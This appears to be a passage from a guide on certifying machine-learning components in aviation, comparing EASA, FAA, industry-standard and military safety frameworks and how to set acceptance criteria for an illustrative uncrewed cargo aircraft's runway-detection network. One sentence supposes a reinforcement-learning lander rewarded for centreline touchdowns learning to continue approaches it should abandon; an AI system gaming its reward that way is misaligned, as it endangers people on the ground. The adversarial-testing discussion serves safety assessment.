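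Some of those objectives mean little for a neural network. DO-178C requires developers to measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise, because code that no test reaches may contain an undetected fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises every neuron to some degree. A developer could therefore reach 100% coverage with a single photograph of a runway and learn almost nothing about the network.

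### Where an argument enters

When no accepted standard fits, the applicant and the authority must agree on another way to show compliance. EASA records the agreement in a Certification Review Item or issues a special condition, an extra requirement for a feature that the existing rules do not cover. The FAA uses an issue paper. An assurance case is most useful at this point, because the applicant has to explain why the evidence it proposes would be enough.

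EASA has had a special condition for machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, since April 2022. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA was already handling applications from several manufacturers through special conditions and review items, and expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois predicted that the first approvals would probably go to systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection.

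The newer objectives also leave room for argument, because several require a "sufficient" or "adequate" result without giving a figure. Werner and colleagues treat EASA's objectives as groundwork for an assurance case. Their method covers only some of the objectives, and they warn that it would not support a complete case.

### Learning assurance as a set of objectives

EASA uses learning assurance in place of the missing link between requirement and code. A developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the component performs as required, and that it can handle new inputs. EASA draws the process as a W. Ordinary development follows a V, down from requirements to design and back up through testing. The W adds a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model.

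The objectives are in Issue 2 of EASA's AI Concept Paper, published in March 2024. It is guidance, so an applicant has to meet them only if a special condition or review item brings them into its project. They include:

| Objective | What EASA asks for | Possible evidence for the runway finder |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the component's operating conditions and trace them to those of the whole system | A table linking "dusk" to ranges of image brightness and contrast |
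| DM-07, DM-08 | Set requirements for the data and check the data against them | An audit of the labels, and of the airfields and weather in the images |
| LM-01 | Describe the model's architecture | A description of the network's inputs, layers and outputs |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test against them on independent data | Position errors on approaches outside the training set |
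| LM-03 | Identify the training environment, and qualify it if the case relies on it | A record of the training computers and software libraries |
| LM-04 | Put quantified limits on how well the model generalises | A justified bound on the gap between test error and error in service |
| LM-06 | Show that moving the model to the aircraft has not degraded it | A comparison of outputs before and after conversion |

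LM-04 is probably the hardest to meet. A developer can measure the error on its test images, but a bound on errors in new images depends on assumptions about how they will resemble the ones the developer already has. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. MLEAP, EASA's research project on machine-learning approval, has looked for practical methods.

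EASA's vocabulary can confuse people from the car industry or British defence. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain (OD) and reserves "operational design domain" (ODD) for the learned component. Werner and colleagues say the ODD needs finer detail because the developer uses it to choose data and to decide what should happen when an input falls outside it. The cargo aircraft's OD might include landing in light rain. The component's ODD would also have to specify how much of the lens the water may cover and how often each condition occurs.

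Covering that domain with data is difficult. EASA wants evidence that the verification leaves no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the range of conditions into small boxes, or hypercubes, and checking the data in each one. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) identifies the number of dimensions as a major engineering obstacle. If, for illustration, the runway finder's developers describe each approach by six quantities and divide each quantity into ten bands, they have a million boxes. Adding two more quantities brings the total to 100 million. Many boxes will describe physically impossible conditions and others will be nearly identical, but the developers need an argument for leaving any of them empty.

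### EASA's proposed rules

EASA took the first step from guidance to rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for AI trustworthiness (DS.AI) and acceptable means of compliance. The consultation was open until 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list, although AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would last three months.

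The proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers AI at Levels 1 and 2 of a four-level scale of authority, which EASA (2026) described to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. Level 1 AI assists people. Level 2 AI takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

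The developer could argue that the runway finder is Level 2 if a supervisor on the ground follows each landing and can order the aircraft to climb away. Without a supervisor, it looks like Level 3, which the proposal does not cover. EASA says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks authorities to check that the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It would be hard to argue that a supervisor who watches eight landings at once, or has two seconds to react, provides oversight.

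#### AI assurance

How much assurance a system needs depends on how much authority it has and how severe the effects of its failure would be. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article in Halldale's aviation training press, EASA said it had deliberately limited how critical the permitted systems could be and had ruled out learning during operation. Developers have to train offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change. They must define the operating domain, keep their data sets independent, and show that the data represent the conditions of use. Once the system is in service, the organisation must monitor measurable indicators and keep records that investigators can trace.

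The exact position of the cap is less clear. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial blog post on drone rules, says the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. It describes five hazard classes, from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no impact), and assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. This seems to allow some systems just below the top grade. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only learned components with no level A or B items. A developer whose hazard assessment gives level B should ask EASA whether the proposal covers their system before relying on it.

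According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects a learned component to meet the full rigour of the level the safety assessment assigns it, even when it is only a small part of a larger system.

#### Human factors and ethics

The human-factors requirements concern whether users understand the system's limits and can step in. EASA distinguishes the explanations that engineers and investigators need from operational explainability, which gives users relevant information in time to act on it. A heat map of the pixels that influenced the network might help an engineer discover that it is tracking a hangar. A warning that the estimate has become unreliable is more useful to the cargo aircraft's supervisor, provided it comes while the aircraft is still high enough to climb away.

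The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable. The runway finder would meet neither condition, since the flight controls follow its estimate and nobody can interpret its weights. EASA is more permissive and accepts some automatic action if the developer can supply enough assurance, explanation and oversight.

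EASA asks applicants, in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, to prevent unfair bias in the data and the trained model. A Level 2 system must not encourage emotional attachment or addictive behaviour, manipulate its users, or have socially unacceptable features. A system that detects runways can easily meet most of these conditions. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also lists the risk that people lose their skills, which could matter more because a ground supervisor who has watched many good landings may be slow to recognise a bad one.

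#### The link to the EU AI Act

EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU AI Act. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components. The manufacturer of the cargo aircraft would therefore meet most of the requirements through aviation approval, in a form EASA has adapted. For example, Waller's slides match the ethics objectives to the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight.

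NPA 2025-07 is generic, and EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would connect it to existing aviation regulations. EASA's terms of reference list rules on air crew, air traffic control, aerodromes, drone traffic and information security, among others. EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but it does not appear to have been published. It was not on EASA's consultation list in late July, and EASA's paper for the September conference mentions only the first proposal. Until the second is published, applicants can read the general requirements but will not know how they fit into the approval of a particular aircraft.

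### Advanced automation and reinforcement learning

On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which goes beyond the draft rules. It explores Level 3, or "advanced automation", including operations where the human user is "remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). This category fits the cargo aircraft much better than Levels 1 and 2 do. Comments closed on 12 August. A final version would still be guidance, which EASA could later turn into rules.

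Issue 03 also covers symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Much of the learning-assurance process is hard to apply to reinforcement learning. The runway finder learns from images labelled from survey data, so an auditor can check the labels and count the images that show snow. A system that learned to land by trial and error in a simulator would have no such labels, so its developers would have to justify the simulator and the reward instead. The situations it trained on would also depend on what it had already learned to do. A system rewarded for touching down close to the centreline, for example, might learn to continue approaches that it should abandon.

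Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of AI systems at Level 2 or Level 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B, where humans cannot override the AI, until 2050. These dates are Mitchell's reading of EASA's plans, so developers should not treat them as commitments.

### The draft industry standard

Industry is writing a standard that both Europe and the United States could adopt. The American engineering body SAE International calls it ARP6983, and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their joint committee, formed in 2019, includes companies, authorities and universities. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, says the standard covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems.

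#### The machine learning constituent

The draft's basic unit is the machine learning constituent, a bounded set of one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. For the cargo aircraft, it would contain the network, the code that crops and resizes each image, and the code that converts the network's output into metres. If the cropping code cut off the end of the runway, the estimate would be wrong even if the network did what it was trained to do. Assuring the network and this code together gives the developer a better chance of finding such faults. A constituent can span several items of software and hardware or form part of a single one.

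#### The development process

The developer starts, as usual, from the system requirements and the safety assessment, and derives the constituent's requirements and architecture. It then collects and prepares data, divides them into training, validation and test sets, and designs and trains the model. In the draft, validation means checking whether the requirements are correct and complete, and verification means checking whether the data sets, the processing and the trained model meet those requirements.

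The developer next implements the constituent in conventional software and hardware under DO-178C and DO-254, which apply unchanged. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress a check that links the machine learning and conventional development processes. The developer has to confirm that the model performs on the aircraft as it did after training, which is possible only once the parts are integrated. Testing each software item separately would not reveal that rounding in the onboard processor had shifted the estimate sideways.

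#### Severity and the limits of the first issue

The hazard assessment determines which objectives apply and what documents the developer must produce. It can also rule out the standard altogether, because Issue 1 covers nothing above DAL C or the equivalent levels for ground systems. The standard applies only to models that are trained by supervised learning, in which each training example has a correct answer, and that do not adapt once in use. It excludes human factors and information security, so an applicant could comply fully without addressing an attack such as a pattern painted beside the runway to mislead a camera.

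The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but it also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and accepted errors. These statements are hard to reconcile without a good requirement. If a runway finder is five metres out on one landing in a thousand (illustrative figures), whether it is correct depends on whether the requirement permits that. The standard can guide the developer towards meeting the threshold, but someone still has to justify the threshold for the particular aircraft and runway.

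Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. EUROCAE's reports on human factors and security had the same target date, and its reports on worked use cases and reinforcement learning had a target of June 2027.

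After publication, EASA and the FAA would each still have to recognise the standard before it became an accepted means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both agencies had reservations. EASA worried that the standard would come too late for its rulemaking and wanted it to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems. The FAA thought it focused too much on the development process and too little on the finished model.

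### The FAA's case-by-case route

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA wants applicants to use existing safety processes wherever those work, and to propose new ones only where they clearly do not. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing during use, and will start with learned AI. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and build it.

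The roadmap recommends starting with narrow, low-criticality functions and gaining experience where the risk is lower, for instance on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. The cargo aircraft fits only part of this recommendation. It has nobody on board, but its landing function is not low-criticality, because it can send the aircraft into a fuel truck.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early test of the FAA's approach, in which the applicant was Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. Collins used a compact neural network in a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The function was DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a white paper covering the network's design, ODD, training data, training process and test results. They then agreed on a means of compliance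 and recorded it in an issue paper. The network was only one part of a larger program, but the FAA did not relax its requirements for that reason.

The example shows that existing procedures can accommodate a neural network, but it is an easy test. Bad advice on altitude would normally waste fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. Collins could presumably also compare the network with the older algorithm. Work on airborne collision avoidance has a similar advantage, because the networks that Werner and colleagues describe compress a very large table of precalculated advice. A "Safety Net" preserves the correct entries where compression would lose them. Networks that interpret images of runways lack this advantage, because no table lists the right answer for every image.

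For future projects, the FAA has told industry which properties of the trained model it wants applicants to write requirements for:

- **Precision:** how closely outputs agree with the expected answers in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its ODD, and outside it.
- **Expected error:** the statistical error when the model makes predictions in use.
- **Confidence:** a quantitative measure of how good the calculated output is.
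- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover every valid input.

Applicants would then have to show that the deployed system meets each requirement. EASA asks for many of the same results but puts more weight on how the developer reached them. Suppose two teams built identical runway-detection models, but only one kept careful records. Both models would score the same on precision and sensitivity, but the team without records couldn't show that its test images had stayed out of training, so its scores would be much less credible.

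An FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), appeared in June but covers work done between September 2021 and September 2024. The researchers assessed ways to verify learned components and to contain their failures, including run-time assurance, which checks a system as it operates. They recommend new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and say that safety-critical uses need significant advances in both. Their recommendations go further than the roadmap's preference for existing methods, but a research report does not change what the FAA will accept.

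### What has no accepted route

In October 2026, neither authority had a published, generally accepted standard for airborne machine learning at any DAL. An applicant can negotiate its own means of compliance for simpler functions, but other functions have no established route to compliance.

| Function | Nearest route |
|---|---|
| Advice to a pilot from a frozen model, DAL D | FAA issue paper, with the Collins precedent; EASA special condition or review item |
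| Frozen model trained by supervised learning, DAL C | Agreement with the authority; ED-324 if it is published and recognised |
| Any learned component at DAL B | None agreed; EASA's proposal might cover some cases |
| Any learned component at DAL A | None |
| A component that keeps learning in flight | None |
| A component trained by reinforcement learning | None; EASA's Issue 03 is exploratory |
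| Operation without real-time human oversight | None; EASA's Issue 03 is exploratory |

The EASA proposal also offers little guidance for language models used for safety functions. Waller classes them as hybrid AI, and according to 120magl the proposal excludes hybrid AI with a high safety impact.

The runway finder was trained on labelled images and is frozen, so it suits all these routes. Approval is difficult because a misleading estimate could have severe consequences and the aircraft has no pilot. If the safety assessment leaves the runway finder at level A or B, the developer can try to negotiate a means of compliance, though neither authority has yet agreed one in general. The developer can also redesign the aircraft to depend less on the network, for example by adding an independent monitor and using it to justify a lower level for the network.

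## Setting the acceptance criteria

JSP 936 tells projects to set clear performance targets but gives no figures, and several of EASA's objectives require only a "sufficient" result. The developer of the cargo aircraft must therefore propose acceptance criteria, the conditions it has to show are met before the aircraft is approved, and persuade the approving authority to agree to them. These criteria include failure rates and other conditions, such as a limit on a supervisor's workload.

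A developer can get from the ODD to a list of measurable criteria in six steps:

1. Bound the ODD. The criteria apply only to the runways, light and weather it lists.
2. List the hazards. The main one here is landing off the runway because of a misleading estimate. Running short of fuel after repeated abandoned approaches is another.
3. Grade the severity of each hazard on a published scale.
4. Choose a tolerable rate for each hazard.
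5. Divide that rate among the components that could cause or prevent the hazard.
6. Turn each component's share into something a tester can measure.

The last step needs its own argument. In the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, the writer replaces a claim that a component has some property, such as accuracy, with a claim that it meets a set of requirements. The writer must then support a side claim that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. "Within five metres of the true position" (an illustrative figure) is well-defined but incomplete, because it leaves out the height at which the limit applies and how long an error may last. It is valid only if five metres is the point at which the aircraft is in danger of leaving the runway.

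Developers usually take the severity grades and tolerable rates from an existing scheme. Civil aviation, the Pentagon and British safety law each has one, and the three can give different results for the same aircraft.

### The civil severity table

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on system safety for large civil aircraft, pairs each grade of severity with a likelihood:

| Severity | Typical effect | Likelihood allowed | Average probability per flight hour |
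|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | Any | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
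| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

The last figure, one per billion flight hours, comes from rough arithmetic. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That set a limit of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record, but it does not treat the figures in the table as goals for the accident rate.

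The severity grade can depend on small details. The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple fatalities". If the cargo aircraft could hit a fuel truck with one person in it, the developer might grade the failure hazardous, but with two people in the truck the failure would be catastrophic and the tolerable rate would be 100 times lower. The table is also written for aircraft with people on board, so the developer and the authority would have to agree how to grade the loss of an empty one.

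Suppose, for illustration, that the developer proposes a target of one off-runway landing per 1,000,000 landings. The FAA converts a probability per flight to a probability per hour by dividing by one hour, so this is one per million flight hours. That is low enough for a major failure, but ten times too high for a hazardous one and 1,000 times too high for a catastrophic one. The developer might reply that a truck is rarely in the way. Under the guidance, an applicant can include the probability of such a condition, but should provide statistically valid data and proof that the condition is independent of the failure. Trucks may well stand closer to the runway in bad weather, which is also when the camera is most likely to be wrong.

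The verbal grades and the numerical limits can lead to different conclusions. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of the type. At the proposed rate, a small fleet that makes 300,000 landings in its lifetime (an illustrative figure) would have 0.3 accidents on average, and about a one in four chance of at least one. Someone could argue that this meets the verbal definition, although the rate is 1,000 times the numerical limit. The FAA wants applicants to use both, and will not accept a number that meets the limit if experience shows that the failure can happen.

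No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe, and multiple failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. This rule may matter more to the cargo aircraft than any figure in the table. If a misleading estimate could be catastrophic, the aircraft needs something else to catch it.

The FAA reserves its numerical criteria for "statistically controllable" causes, such as equipment that wears out at a known rate, and addresses mistakes in requirements and design through development assurance. A misleading estimate doesn't fit neatly into either group, because nothing has broken but the errors occur at a rate that a tester can try to measure. The applicant should ask the authority early whether that rate can be included in the calculation.

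### The Pentagon's risk matrix

American military programmes use the Department of Defense's 2012 system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*. A catalogue entry, GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists an amendment of September 2023 as the current version. According to a Pentagon presentation, also titled *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), the amendment dealt with harm to civilians. The presentation also reports that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition, 882F, would follow if the group recommended it and a Pentagon council approved. The Department of the Air Force's safety supplement of May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cites 882E. A project should check whether 882F has been issued before it adopts 882E's tables.

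The 2012 text combines severity with probability to give a level of risk. The figures in the first column come from an optional appendix:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
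| Remote (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in 1,000,000) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | None | None | None | None |

"Catastrophic" has a broader meaning here than in civil aviation. One death is enough, and so is a loss of $10 million. A crash that destroys an expensive cargo aircraft but hurts nobody could therefore be rated the same as one that kills someone. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that might put three or more people in hospital, and losses from $1 million to $10 million.

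The Department of Defense lets each programme choose the unit for its probabilities, such as flight hours, missile firings, years of service or the life of one item, and the choice can change the risk level. The target of one accident in 1,000,000 landings is just inside the "remote" band, so a catastrophic accident at that rate is a Serious risk. If each aircraft makes 5,000 landings in its life (illustrative), the same rate gives one accident per 200 aircraft lifetimes, which is in the "occasional" band and makes the risk High. Both calculations are correct, but a reviewer who sees only the word "Serious" cannot tell which unit the developer used. The programme has to document its numerical definitions, and the reviewer should read them before looking at the matrix.

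Under the standard, a risk is acceptable if the appropriate authority will accept it without further mitigation. The risk level helps determine who that authority is, but does not by itself settle whether the risk is acceptable. The programme should eliminate each hazard if it can. Otherwise it should reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, and prefer design changes to warnings and training. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), an engineering paper that applies a car-safety standard to military systems, finds little in MIL-STD-882E about which mitigations suit which level of risk.

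#### Levels of rigour for software

The matrix is not enough for software. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and does not allow programmes to base it on historical data. Instead, a programme grades how much control the software has, on a scale from 1 (autonomous) to 5 (no effect on safety). It combines that grade with the severity of the hazard to get a criticality index, which sets the minimum work:

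| Index | Required analysis and testing | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm that it has no effect on safety | None |

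The runway finder is in control category 1 if nothing can intervene in time to correct it. An independent monitor with time to act would move it to category 2. For a catastrophic hazard, however, both categories give an index of 1, so the monitor would reduce the risk but not the amount of work required. The index changes to 2 only in category 3, which requires redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition.

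An index of 1 calls for analysis of the code, which would reveal little about the network's behaviour because that depends on its weights. A strict reviewer might therefore treat the work as incomplete and record a High risk. The programme manager would then have to pay for the missing work or ask the responsible authority to accept the risk. A programme can get approval for tailored tables, which might replace part of the code analysis with evidence about the data. In slides published in 2023 by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, a speaker noted that 882E contained no guidance on machine learning.

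### Reasonably practicable

Meeting a target may not be enough to satisfy British safety law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to control risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually describe this as reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to the Health and Safety Executive's guide *ALARP "at a glance"*, an employer should adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

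The test comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about securing the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. In HSE's examples of the extremes, spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is plainly justified.

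For most decisions between those extremes, inspectors compare the employer's measures with recognised good practice. Dstl found no such practice for learned components in 2021, so the cargo aircraft's developer may have to argue from first principles. Suppose a second camera of a different type would prevent harm worth £5 million over the life of the fleet, at a net cost of £8 million (illustrative figures). The camera would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the operator might still have to fit it, because a cost 1.6 times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. The operator can be expected to spend more if the original risk is larger.

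ALARP leaves to judgement how far the cost of a safety measure must exceed its benefit before a developer can reject it. Guidance from HSE (2025) requires the disproportion to be gross but does not define the term, and HSE notes that the courts have given little help. The analyst must put a price on injuries and deaths and estimate how many accidents the measure would prevent, which for a new component may be mostly guesswork. ALARP does not require every conceivable safeguard or guarantee that no accidents will happen. In practice, the developer needs both a target and a record of the measures it rejected and why.

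### Dividing the target

Suppose the authority accepts a target of one landing off the runway in 1,000,000 because of a misleading estimate. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The developer gives the learned component and an independent monitor a share each:

- The component may give a misleading estimate in 1 of 1,000 landings.
- The monitor may miss 1 in 1,000 of those misleading estimates.

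Multiplying the shares gives an expected rate of one accident per 1,000,000 landings, or one a century for a fleet that makes 10,000 landings a year. That fleet would have about ten misleading estimates a year, and the monitor should catch nearly all of them.

The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that the monitor misses the component's real errors no more often than it missed errors in its own tests. Low sun might affect both the component and the monitor. If the monitor misses 1 in 10 of the component's real errors instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected rate is one accident a year across the fleet.

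The developer could divide the target differently, for instance by allowing the component 1 in 100 and the monitor 1 in 10,000. The product is the same, but the monitor would have to deal with 100 misleading estimates a year, and the developer would have to demonstrate a much lower miss rate. The target also covers only one cause. A burst tyre or a survey error can also put the aircraft on the grass, and each needs its own share of the total the authority will tolerate.

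The shares are easier to check if the developer also writes down what each one depends on. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), of the Norwegian assurance company DNV, do this with "assurance contracts", which pair each guarantee with its assumptions. For the cargo aircraft, the contracts might be:

| Part | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component | A misleading estimate in no more than 1 of 1,000 landings | The aircraft is inside the ODD and the lens is clean |
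| Monitor | Misses no more than 1 in 1,000 misleading estimates | It receives a position from sensors other than the camera |
| Flight controls | The aircraft climbs away whenever the monitor rejects an estimate | The rejection comes while the aircraft is high enough |

A reviewer can then check whether a guarantee could fail even when its assumptions hold, and whether one part could meet its guarantee without satisfying an assumption that another part relies on. Here the monitor's contract sets a miss rate for detecting errors but no height by which it must detect them. The monitor could meet that rate and still warn the flight controls too late, so its contract also needs a time limit.

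McGeorge and Glomsrud developed the method while working on an autonomous ferry. A single assurance case for the ferry had grown too large, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to share all their details. The method assesses the strength of each argument directly instead of using fixed integrity levels, because McGeorge and Glomsrud think technology changes too fast for past experience to justify such levels. A developer seeking civil approval would still need a DAL, but could use the contracts to organise the evidence.

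### No worse than a human

When a machine replaces a person, people often propose human performance as the minimum standard. *Measuring Reliability*, a discussion card for British defence teams made with Dstl, asks that systems perform at least as reliably as the people or traditional systems they replace. This standard is easy to explain to a minister or a commander but hard to turn into a test.

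The developer first has to decide which human to compare the system with. An experienced captain, a newly qualified pilot and a tired pilot at the end of a night shift will not land equally well. The system might not replace a pilot on board. If the operator currently flies the route with a remote pilot, that person's landings are the relevant comparison. If it sends supplies by road, a comparison with any pilot may be irrelevant.

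The conditions also have to match. Pilots divert in bad enough weather, so their record leaves out landings they refused to attempt. The mix of conditions can change the result too. Suppose pilots land off the runway once per million landings in any light, while the cargo aircraft does so 0.5 times per million by day and four times per million at dusk (illustrative figures). If nine landings in ten are by day, the aircraft averages 0.85 per million and does better than the pilots. At a base where half the landings are at dusk, the same aircraft averages 2.25 and does much worse than the pilots. Setting a separate limit for each condition prevents the mix from deciding the result.

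Measuring the pilot's performance is harder still. Accident records contain only the mistakes that pilots failed to correct, so it would be unfair to compare them with every misleading estimate the network produces. The fair comparison is between a pilot with an aircraft and the network with its monitor and flight controls. Accidents will be too rare to count in a simulator trial, so testers would have to compare something more common, such as distance from the centreline at touchdown, and show that it predicts accidents. There may also be no official figure to use instead, since the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assess flight-crew errors quantitatively.

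Even a fair comparison with human pilots doesn't show whether errors will be repeated across the fleet. Every aircraft carries the same network, so all of them may make the same mistake at a runway that pilots might misjudge in different ways. The human standard works best as a minimum requirement, alongside a separate limit on accidents across the fleet.

### Other criteria

#### Misidentified targets

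The unarmed cargo aircraft needs no criterion for misidentifying targets, but for a weapon this may be the most important one. An error rate alone can mislead. Suppose a classifier recognises every military vehicle and wrongly marks 1% of civilian vehicles as military. On a test range with 100 of each, it marks 101 vehicles as military, and one of them is civilian. On a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles and ten military ones, it marks 20 as military, and half of them are civilian. The criterion should therefore limit both the error rate per vehicle and, for a stated setting, the share of vehicles marked as military that are civilian.

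*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* similarly argues that reliability depends on the use and the user and is not one simple measure. Wood wants any assessment to include the institutions and operations around the weapon, such as people who check a target before an attack. That seems right, but the classifier's own error rate is still needed, because without it nobody knows how many mistakes those people will have to catch.

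#### Calibrated uncertainty

Some learned components report a confidence level with each output. The component is calibrated if its confidence levels match how often its outputs are correct, so that about 99% of the positions it reports with 99% confidence are within tolerance. Calibration matters if the aircraft uses the confidence level to decide whether to continue an approach. As an illustration, a criterion might require that no more than 1 in 1,000 of the estimates reported with 99.9% confidence be outside tolerance.

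Testers should check calibration separately for each important condition. Too little confidence on clear days can cancel out too much confidence in snow, making the combined results look well calibrated. A well-calibrated component can still be useless. One that reported 50% confidence every time and was right half the time would be perfectly calibrated, but the aircraft could never rely on it to land. A second criterion should limit how often low confidence makes the aircraft abandon a good approach.

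#### Resistance to deception

Using a failure rate assumes that errors happen at some natural frequency, but an enemy who finds a pattern that misleads the camera can use it on every landing. The civil safety table does not cover this, because the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that an applicant must consider. British guidance also treats deliberate attack separately. *The UK's AI Principles* distinguishes reliability, which is consistent performance within set limits, from robustness, which is the ability to cope with inputs outside the intended design without failing catastrophically. *Measuring Security* adds protection against cyberattack, espionage and misuse.

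A testable criterion has to describe the attacker. For the cargo aircraft, it might specify someone who can place painted sheets beside the runway, has seen the aircraft land and does not have a copy of the network. An independent team with the same access and knowledge then gets a fixed time to try to make the aircraft follow a misleading estimate. If the team fails, the result applies only to that kind of attacker. The criterion should change if someone steals the network.

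#### Operator workload

The FAA grades severity partly by flight crew workload. A slight increase is minor, a significant one is major, and one so excessive that nobody can rely on the crew to do their tasks properly is hazardous. The cargo aircraft has no crew, but it may have a supervisor on the ground. If the safety case relies on that person to stop a bad landing, it needs to set limits on how many aircraft they watch and how quickly they must react. The FAA gives credit for crew action only if the action does not require exceptional skill or interfere with other safety tasks, which would be a reasonable test for a supervisor too.

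The monitor needs a limit on false alarms as well as on misses, because a monitor that rejected every estimate would never miss a misleading one. If a monitor rejects 1 good approach in 20 (an illustrative figure), a fleet attempting 10,000 landings a year will abandon about 500 of them, and the supervisors may learn to ignore its warnings.

### How criteria go wrong

A criterion can measure something other than the hazard. Suppose one system for locating the runway is off by 1 metre on every landing, while another is off by 0.4 metres on 999 landings and by 60 metres on the thousandth. A criterion based on average error would favour the second, which averages about 0.46 metres, although only the first is safe. The criterion should instead count landings with a dangerous error. It should not count individual images, since one bad image may do no harm.

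Developers can also choose the threshold after seeing the results. A team whose system fails at five metres but passes at six can usually think of a reason why six is safe enough. It can also turn a fail into a pass by discarding images with spray on the lens or by dropping dusk from the ODD. Some of these changes may be justified, for example if the operator doesn't need to land at dusk. The early agreement on criteria that the Pentagon's framework needs would help here too, provided it also covers exclusions and the method of calculation. The FAA likewise advises applicants to agree early on how they will show compliance. If anything changes after the agreement, the team should test again on new data.

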